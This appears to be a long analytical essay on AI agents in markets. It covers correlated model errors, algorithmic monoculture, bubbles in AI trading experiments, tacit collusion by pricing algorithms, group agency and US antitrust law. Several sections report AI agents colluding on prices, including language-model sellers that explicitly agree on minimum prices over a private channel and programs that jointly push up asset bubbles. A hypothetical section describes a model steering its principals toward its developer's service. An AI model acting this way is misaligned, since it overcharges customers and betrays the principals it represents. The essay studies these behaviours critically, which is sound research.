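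Unlike a marketplace's rules, which cover only trades made there, a developer's norms apply wherever its agents trade, and they may govern both sides of a bargain. Suppose the owner of a bicycle would accept as little as $55, a buyer would pay up to $80, and both use the developer's agents, which share these limits and split the difference. The price is $67.50, and the developer has in effect decided how to divide the gain. The buyer could save $10 by telling her agent that her limit was $60, but she would risk losing the deal if the seller's limit was higher than that. She would be hiding her preferences from an agent that is supposed to represent her, much as Boston's parents hid theirs from the school system.

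## Markets made up of copies of one AI model

If a buyer and a seller can both use one developer's agents, so can everyone else in the market. A thousand copies of one model may add little more knowledge to a price than a single copy would, whereas a thousand human traders each add their own. Some people would go further and say that the copies are a single trader.

### Why a crowd needs independent errors

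In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. His jury theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and that the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. But if the 101 voters are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

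Voters can lack independence even if they never speak to one another. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually rely on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten, even a thousand careful jurors will reach the wrong verdict in about one trial out of ten. Traders who read the same news have this problem too, and if they are copies of one model, they also interpret the news in the same way.

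Prices are more like averages than majority votes, and for an average we can calculate how many independent traders a crowd is worth. Suppose *n* traders estimate the size of a wheat harvest. Their errors average out to zero over many harvests and have the same variance, σ², which is the average squared error. The correlation between any two traders' errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The error of the traders' average estimate then has a variance of

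σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent traders:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 10 traders count as | 1,000 traders count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

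When *r* is 0.5, half the variance of each trader's error comes from something they all share, such as a faulty crop report. Averaging a thousand estimates removes almost all of the other half but none of the shared half. The result is no more accurate than the average of two independent estimates, which also halves the variance.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly the errors of copies of the same model are correlated in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 models about quantities that people can only estimate, like the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of two copies of the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have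 reduced the error by at least 74% if the copies' errors on each question had been unbiased and independent.

The copies' answers to a question were scattered around the model's usual answer, so averaging them recovered that answer, which was often wrong. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but hardly changed the shared error. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily have mistaken this agreement for accuracy. The models were fairly small, so the figures may differ for the leading ones.

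Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the same experiment, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, at which thirty answers count as about 1.65 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in similar tension among human voters, because good training and good evidence make people more reliable but also more alike.

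In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen, but people disagreed about many of the questions, so some shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

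The closest evidence to a prediction market comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if everyone reasonably gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, every forecast was too low. The human figures also come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

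A market has an advantage over a simple vote, which gives the best model no more weight than the worst. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, although the best model was right 90.5% of the time and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a prediction market, the best model would gain influence because money moves towards traders with good records, as it did among Ana, Ben and Chloe. Among copies of one model, however, the trader with the best record is probably just the luckiest.

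### Why firms might still choose the same model

Firms may know that sharing a model makes their decisions less independent and still choose to share one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses this problem for two firms that are hiring.

Suppose two firms each want one employee, and only one of the three applicants is good. A firm can use its own interviewer, who ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, or buy software that does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. Interviewers make independent mistakes, but the software gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second firm takes the highest applicant left on its list. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

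| | Rival uses its own interviewer | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own interviewer** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the software** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm is more likely to hire the good applicant if it uses the software, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, down from 44% when both relied on their own interviewers. This is because when the first firm overlooks her, a second interviewer will find her 70% of the time, while the shared ranking will put her next only half the time.

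Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, however accurate the human interviewers are. But the loss can be small. In this example, the chance that either firm hires the good applicant falls from 88% to 85%, and software that was right more than 76% of the time would make both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

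Some people can lose a lot even when the average loss is small. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that were filling the same kind of job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of them got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, which independent interviewers would also have noticed.

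### Copies that trade with one another

Shared mistakes can do more damage in asset markets, because expecting a price can help bring it about. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) had six AI forecasters predict the price of an asset worth 60. The current price was the average forecast of the next price plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05 to allow for interest. If all six forecast 60, the price was 60, but if all six forecast 100, it was about 98.

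The experiment tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies. Four models always produced a bubble, defined as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Ten never did, and one had mixed results. Copies of Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. A market of six different models was much harder to predict. It had a bubble in about half of its 50 runs, though only two of the six models produced bubbles in markets of their own copies.

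The traders also adapted to the others in their market. When one copy of Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of a model that was prone to bubbles, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and tried to predict the others' forecasts instead. It earned more than they did, and the price swings became larger.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran markets in which twenty copies of one model traded a share worth 14. The price stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3 but was typically off by about 10 with GPT-4o mini. Two versions of Meta's Llama model differed just as widely. Markets split between two models often had pricing errors between those of the two models alone, but some were as bad as the worse model alone. A market of copies can therefore be at least as stable as a mixed one, depending heavily on which model is copied.

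The copies started with the same cash and shares, and each kept private notes on its plans and past trades. They could trade only because some were willing to buy at prices at which others were willing to sell. Across the experiment, agents traded more when their forecasts differed more.

Traders herd when they all move in the same direction, often because they follow one another or the same news. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested the effect of false news. Each AI trader saw an estimate of a share's value, along with eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When every trader ran on the same model, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42–68% of orders moved the price towards the share's value, depending on the model, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral. The comments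 told the traders to use a lower estimate, so the experiment was partly a test of gullibility. But in a varied market, gullible traders would lose money to traders who knew better, and this market had no such traders.

Buying from several AI companies might not solve this. A separate test in the same paper compared the behavior of seven models after removing each model's response to the gap between price and value. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

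### A society of two million agents

A large population can also fail for the simpler reason that its members ignore one another. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, could outperform its best member. They posted 2,158 very hard academic questions there and waited for replies.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
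| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% |
| At least one comment on MoltBook | 0.19% |
| The MoltBook discussion as a whole | 0.14% |

The main cause was that 98.4% of the questions received no comments. On the 35 that did, the discussion as a whole was right 8.6% of the time, while the two models alone scored 14.3% and 20.0%. Li and colleagues also posted 103 easy arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread across several comments. Only ten drew replies from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts to solve them were correct.

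This is poor evidence about markets, because MoltBook is a forum and its agents had no particular reason to answer. By contrast, a trader who knows something that the price does not reflect can make money from it. Payment might have led the agents to answer, but it would not have made their errors independent.

### One agent with many accounts

If a thousand copies of one model buy the same share on the same news, one might argue that they are really a single trader with a thousand accounts. A woman who runs the same program on accounts with ten brokers is still one agent. On this view, the copies share one set of beliefs and habits, which belong to the model.

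However, the copies may work for different people. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents haggled on both sides of the same sale. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers investors whose individual AI advisers all run on a few models. The advisers might all misjudge a share in the same way, but a retired client may need cash this year while a younger one wants growth.

The copies share a policy, the rule that turns what an agent is told and observes into actions, but they can have different goals. A chess program that plays itself uses the same policy to attack as White and defend as Black. If copies of one model represent the buyer and the seller of a bicycle, the seller's copy may have information that the buyer's copy lacks, such as that the seller would accept $55. The seller's copy also aims for a higher price, and the buyer's copy for a lower one. The copies have different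 representations and goals, so they are two agents by List's definition.

A woman with ten accounts would accept a $10 loss in one for a $25 gain in another, because all the money is hers. A copy that lost $10 of its principal's money so that another copy's principal could gain $25 would be cheating its own principal.

A defender of the one-agent view might reply that the copies' instructions are superficial, and that the copies are like one actor who plays both Hamlet and Claudius. But we count one actor because he has aims of his own, such as pleasing the audience, that explain both performances. Copies might have such an aim too. Suppose training had left a model with a preference for its developer's payment service, and the buyer's copy and the seller's copy both steered their principals towards it. Their haggling would still serve the two principals, but the steering would serve neither.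 Even then, a common aim would not be enough to make the copies one agent, just as it is not enough to make List's striking workers one agent.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Copies may be able to cooperate where other traders can't, which seems to favour the one-agent view. Suppose two boats fish the same stock of cod. They have different owners, but exact copies of the same program decide how much each catches. The table shows what a boat earns.

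| | Other boat holds back | Other boat fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **This boat holds back** | $3,000 | $0 |
| **This boat fishes hard** | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Each boat earns more by fishing hard whatever the other does, but both earn more if both hold back than if both fish hard. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the two firms that bought the same hiring software faced one too.

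Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* that players who know they reason in the same way should expect to reach the same conclusion. He called this reasoning superrationality. It is most persuasive for exact copies. If both copies have the same information and neither uses random numbers, they will do the same thing. The only possible outcomes are then $3,000 each and $1,000 each, so a copy that understands this will hold back.

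The usual objection is that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, and fishing hard earns at least $1,000 more whatever the other boat does. The dispute is about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what another agent will do, even when it cannot influence that agent. If it should, holding back can be the better choice even when the copies aren't exact. Suppose they make the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Holding back then earns $3,000*q* on average, and fishing hard earns $1,000*q* + $5,000(1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

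Even if the copies hold back, they need not be one agent. Each holds back because it expects to earn its own owner $3,000 instead of $1,000, so we can explain what both do without assuming they share a goal.

Another of Hofstadter's puzzles shows the difference between copies and a single agent more clearly. A trillionaire promises a billion dollars to one of twenty people if exactly one of them sends a telegram, and forbids them to confer. Twenty exact copies without random numbers would all make the same choice, so nobody would win. If each copy could make its own random draw, the best shared policy would be to send a telegram with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one copy would then send a telegram about 38% of the time. A single agent who controlled all twenty people would have one of them send a telegram and would win every time.

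If the copies could talk, they could choose a sender, but each would want its own principal to get the money. They could overcome this by taking superrationality a step further and following the policy that would be best for the twenty principals on average, as if each copy did not yet know which one it worked for. Each would then let another copy's principal have the billion. This resembles the contracts that John and David signed about pizza, except that the copies would need nobody to enforce them. Copies that always acted this way would have a common goal and would accept losses for it, so the one-agent view would be much more plausible. Their principals might object, since none of them had hired an agent to maximise the average result for all twenty.

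### Information, competition and separate agents

A market of copies may lose independent information, competition between traders, or separate agents. Each of these losses can happen without all of the others, though people who worry that AI traders will all be the same often treat them as a single loss.

| Example | Independent information | Competition | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model buy wheat for 1,000 rival bakers | Mostly lost | Kept | Kept |
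| Two shops with different models learn to keep prices high | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| One company buys ten rival shops and runs them for their joint profit, but keeps their different models | Kept | Lost | Lost |

The bakers' agents may all expect a bad harvest that never comes, and so pay too much for wheat, even while trying to outbid one another. Giving the bakers different models would restore some of the lost information, though perhaps not much if the models were all very capable. This would not help with the company that owns ten shops, which already uses different models. Selling those shops to ten independent owners would make the shops separate agents again, even if every owner switched to the same model.

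Whether those ten owners would compete is harder to predict. Copies that set prices for rival shops might undercut one another as ordinary shopkeepers do, or they might hold back like the two fishing boats. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing markets made up of one model with markets that mix different models.

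## Tacit collusion between pricing algorithms

The two fishing boats could hold back because copies of one program ran them both. Sellers who reason differently can also hold back from cutting prices if each expects the others to punish a cut. When sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, economists call it tacit collusion. Such sellers look more like a single agent than ordinary traders do, because they seem to pursue a joint profit and punish anyone who undercuts the others.

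### Reward and punishment

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) models a market of four firms. Each sells a slightly different product that costs 1.00 to make, and all four set their prices simultaneously in each period. Customers who find everything too expensive buy nothing. If each firm charges the price that is best for it given the other firms' prices, all four charge 1.33 and each earns 0.082 per potential customer. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05, and each firm would earn 0.201 per potential customer.

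Suppose all four firms charge 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.60 takes so many customers from the others that it earns 0.355, while each rival's profit falls to about 0.10. If the firms competed only once, each would want to cut its price this way. But they compete again in the next period, when the others can respond. Suppose each firm charges 2.05 until any firm charges less, then charges 1.33 forever.

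Whether this deters a cut depends on how much a firm cares about the future. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of profit next period, compared with a unit now. Then:

- Charging 2.05 forever is worth 0.201 / (1 − δ).
- Cutting the price now and charging 1.33 forever after is worth 0.355 + 0.082δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as cutting it if δ is at least (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56. More patient firms don't need a permanent punishment. If δ is 0.95, a common value in experiments, a firm loses more from two periods at 1.33 than it gains from the cut. The threat is also believable, because once the others charge 1.33, a firm can do no better than charge 1.33 itself.

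*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of threshold for two sellers, then allows for price cuts that rivals fail to notice. In Lee's market, if the others notice a cut with probability ρ, the threshold becomes 0.154 / (0.154 + 0.119ρ). If they notice half the time, δ must be at least 0.72. Every firm has to meet the threshold, so one impatient firm can end the collusion.

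Researchers usually report results on a collusion index, where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a joint monopoly:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.141 in Lee's market gives an index of about 0.5. A low index does not always mean low prices. If all four firms charged 3.00, most customers would buy nothing, each firm would earn 0.034, and the index would be about −0.40.

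### From lookup tables to language models

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to charge high prices without instructions to coordinate. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. Each program usually chose the price with the highest value in its table, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the table based on the resulting profit.

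Prices settled well above the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other did the same, and then both prices went back up. The researchers interpreted this as reward and punishment.

Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, in research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. Where two firms competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits tacit collusion, though margins alone can't show whether the firms were threatening each other.

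Unlike Q-learning programs, language models do not need long training in the market where they will work. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues let GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers. According to Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents could not communicate, but they saw past prices and kept notes for themselves over 300 periods. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions and asked for long-run profit in both. In the first, they also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, and in the second, they pointed out that a lower price can increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but much higher with the first.

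The agents' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether these mentions affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed from there. Prices ended up higher than before.

Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first instructions and 29% with the second. Adding a warning against collusion reduced prices but did not eliminate the problem. Keppo and colleagues found that such a warning had a much larger effect on GPT-5 mini. Pairs of patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, but when told to avoid collusion they charged 29% below it, barely above cost.

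### Four models in one market

Lee put a language model in charge of each of the four firms, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it every firm's prices for the last 20 periods. The instructions did not mention undercutting or coordination. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the table shows averages for the last 50 periods.

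| Models in charge of the four firms | Price | Collusion index | Index expected from the unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
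| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The GPT markets have a negative index mainly because prices drifted too high. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices ended between 2.8 and 3.2.

Mixing models raised the index in some markets and lowered it in others. Lee explains this by where each model starts and when it stops adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini firms therefore tended to settle at a higher price. The effects of the two-model mixtures are suggestive at best, since none is clear once Lee allows for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the four-way mixture lowered the index is stronger.

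The firms that kept prices up did not earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms only 0.59. Under the theory of reward and punishment, Gemini should have retaliated. But across all markets after period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, the firm lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude firms did so only 18% of the time. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because the firms had stopped reacting.

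### Why studies disagree about mixing models

Lee concludes that using different models does not by itself reduce collusion, while Keppo and colleagues describe collusion as fragile when sellers differ. Their main experiments used two sellers, at least one of which ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
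| One patient, one that cares only about the current period | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |

The two studies mostly varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed sellers' goals, information or learning methods. A seller that ignores the future isn't deterred by the threat of punishment, and one that can't see a price cut can't respond to it. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model. The most similar experiment by Keppo and colleagues paired models of different sizes, and the price hardly fell. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

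The theory does not fully explain Keppo and colleagues' results either. When one seller cares only about the present, the theory predicts a competitive price of 1.47, but the average price was 1.62.

They also found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all three percentages against the competitive price for two sellers. With four sellers and the same demand, Lee's figure for the competitive price is 1.33, so the average price they found, 1.63, was about 23% above it. Extra sellers probably weakened collusion less than the percentages suggest, although five sellers never settled on a stable price within 1,000 periods.

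The information a seller sees may matter more than the model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. In one setup, the agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each period. Prices stayed high, and customers received 15% of the gains from trade. In another, each agent saw a summary of its own results and chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew its prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. Prices fell nearly to the competitive level, and customers received 95% of the gains.

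Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like Calvano's to find out which difference mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the history with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price.

Hiding a rival's price from a pricing agent doesn't always help customers. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. Its price followed its rival's up and down, usually staying a little lower, and it earned 71% of the profit late in the run. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", because one seller keeps restoring a high price and another profits from undercutting it. They avoid the word "collusion" and do not claim that these patterns are equilibria. Their evidence from mixed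 markets comes from single runs.

### Agents that can talk

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost and were each told to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

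Without the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But identical prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, since sellers with the same costs also charge the same price in a perfectly competitive market. The relevant measure is how far the price is above cost.

Being similar did not always help the agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which hurt them all.

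### AI speculators

Traders in financial markets can collude by buying less. Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $110, and a few speculators know it. The more they buy, the closer the price gets to $110 and the less they earn on each share. Each speculator ignores the harm its purchases do to the others, so together they buy more than a cartel would.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators with Q-learning programs that could not communicate. The programs earned more than traders should under competition, for two different reasons.

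When there was little random trading by others, the programs used the price to monitor one another, in a form of reward and punishment. If the price moved too far, one of them had probably traded too much, and all of them then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could infer too little from the price about what the others had done. Dou and colleagues prove that this kind of punishment can't sustain collusion then, even among perfectly rational traders. The programs still earned high profits because they learned badly. Suppose that buying 1,000 shares earns a program $500 on average, and buying 600 earns it $400. The first time it buys 1,000, other people's trades happen to move against it and it loses $2,000. It goes back to buying 600 and rarely tries 1,000 again, so it never learns that the larger order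 earns more on average. A lucky first result would not mislead it for long, because it would keep buying 1,000 shares and its luck would average out. The programs therefore tend to abandon large orders, and they all earn more when every one of them trades too little.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Neither produced collusive profits at moderate levels of random trading.

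Programs that plan ahead have learned to jointly push an asset's price above its real value, then sell to traders who buy whatever is rising. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why this is harder than ordinary collusion. Once a bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the joint plan. If no large bubble has formed, the others have little means of punishing a speculator that fails to do its part. The programs still sustained the scheme when enough other traders followed the trend.

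Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say there was none. This is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't explain the extra profits.

### High prices without threats

Perhaps sellers, like timid speculators, can keep profits high by mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this with 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's market. They trained each pair, switched off the learning and examined the resulting strategies.

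They first reproduced Calvano's result. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival nearly always cut its price too, and in 98% of pairs both sellers then returned to their earlier pattern of prices. But when they forced a seller to raise its price, the rival usually still cut its own. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices ended up the same from every possible starting point. The return to high prices is therefore poor evidence of punishment, since it usually happens whether the forced change is a cut or an increase.

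Cheating with the one-period price cut that Calvano used was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the theory of punishment predicts. But a seller that chose the best possible series of prices against its partner's fixed strategy could have raised its profits by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because neither program had found such a series.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, a price-based version of the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They take this as evidence that the programs had not learned a general rule for punishing cheating. This test is less convincing than the others, because two sellers that each punished departures from a different price would also do badly together at first.

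Other research supports the view that high prices can come from poor learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite Hansen and colleagues, whose algorithms reached high prices even though they could not punish a rival. They also cite Asker and colleagues, who found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also estimated what they would have earned at prices they did not choose.

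Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced learning algorithms that could choose any price. Punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations, and in the rest, a cut typically gained a seller only hundredths of a percent. This suggests that some algorithms do learn to deter cheating. But the result does not settle the question, because one-period cuts were also unprofitable in most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, where a longer deviation would have been profitable.

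Customers pay too much in either case. The mechanism matters more for deciding whether the sellers form an agent, because a group that stays at a high price by accident isn't acting to keep it there.

### Whether colluding sellers form an agent

Someone who thinks colluding pricing algorithms form a group agent could argue that joint profit is their goal, that the record of past prices is their shared representation of the market, and that punishment is how they correct a member that undercuts the others. On this view, four firms responding to a price cut are like Pettit's robot reaching for a cube that has moved.

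When reward and punishment work as the theory describes, each firm charges 2.05 because it expects to earn more that way, so attributing a goal to the group adds nothing to the explanation. A better test is a change that puts the firms' separate interests in conflict with their joint profit. Suppose that in Lee's market, firm A's cost rises from 1.00 to 1.50. Joint profit is now highest if A raises its price to about 2.51 and the others charge 2.01, which drives most of A's customers to them.

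| | All charge 2.05 | Highest joint profit | Highest joint profit, and each of the others pays A 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's profit | 0.106 | 0.033 | 0.123 |
| Profit of each other firm | 0.201 | 0.242 | 0.212 |
| Total profit | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.758 |

Firm A has no reason to give up most of its sales unless the other firms pay it, and firms that can only watch one another's prices cannot arrange a payment. An observer who thought the group wanted to maximize joint profit would therefore wrongly expect A to do so.

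Algorithms can sometimes divide a market between them. Lee cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by language models each had a cost advantage in one of two goods. Without communicating, each withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. Each firm lost sales of one good and gained sales of the other, so self-interest is again enough to explain its choice.

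The shared record of prices does not give the sellers a shared view of their situation either. In half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, prices settled near the competitive level, and in the other half they settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion in their notes. Each seller's notes are private, and the group has none of its own. The experiment by Fish and colleagues suggests that a seller's notes help guide what it does.

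The sellers in Lee's markets often did nothing to correct an undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs did respond to undercuts, but they also responded to price rises. At the prices that pairs of these programs typically charged, a rise by one seller would have slightly increased their joint profit, so a group pursuing joint profit would have had no reason to push the price back down.

Neither program could transfer the coordination to a new partner, so a defender of group agency might say that it belonged to the pair. This doesn't show that the pair is an agent. Two people who have learned to carry a sofa down a particular staircase may also struggle with anyone else, and we don't conclude that they form a third agent.

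An explicit cartel has a much better claim to agency. Suppose the owners of the four firms meet every month, set a sales quota for each firm, have an accountant check the figures and fine anyone who sells too much. When A's cost rises, the owners can cut its quota and compensate it from the fines or from the other firms' profits. The accountant's figures serve the cartel as a whole, and a majority can adopt a plan that some members carry out despite disliking it. The owners could also decide together how to deal with a newcomer. Garra's two sellers could not coordinate a response in this way, and when Garra added a third seller that priced at random, their prices fell below the competitive benchmark for that market.

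Even so, many cartels would be weak agents. Each firm keeps its own accounts and can gain by secretly exceeding its quota, and courts generally won't enforce the agreement. If members obey only decisions that benefit them individually, we can explain the cartel the same way we explain tacit collusion. Calling the cartel an agent is more plausible if firms regularly accept losses to follow decisions made at its meetings.

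Anthropic's agents with a private channel fall somewhere between the two. They had an agreement, which tacit colluders lack, but agreeing on a minimum price doesn't give a group a standing procedure for setting quotas or settling disputes. In this they resemble List's striking workers, who act together without forming an additional agent. Sellers without a channel can't discuss a new price, so one of them has to charge it first and lose customers until the others follow.

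## How competition law decides when several firms count as one

In the United States, it is illegal for sellers to agree on a minimum price, but usually legal for them to keep prices high merely by watching one another. Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, has banned conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A conspiracy needs at least two parties, so judges have had to decide when companies are separate enough to conspire.

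### One driver and several horses

In 1972 the steel company Copperweld bought the tube maker Regal and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, a separate company whose shares all belonged to Copperweld. David Grohne, who had run Regal, founded a rival company and ordered a tube mill for it. Copperweld sent the mill's manufacturer a warning letter, and two days later the manufacturer backed out. The rival found another supplier but opened nine months late. A jury decided that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and awarded the rival about $2.5 million, which the court tripled.

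In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned this result and held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1, because they have "a complete unity of interest". The Court compared them to a team of horses under a single driver. Copperweld was Regal's only shareholder and could take full control whenever Regal stopped serving its interests. An agreement between the two would add nothing, since Regal already acted for Copperweld's benefit. Regal had been a division of its previous owner, and lawyers generally agreed that a company can't conspire with its own division. The Court saw no reason why separate incorporation should change that.

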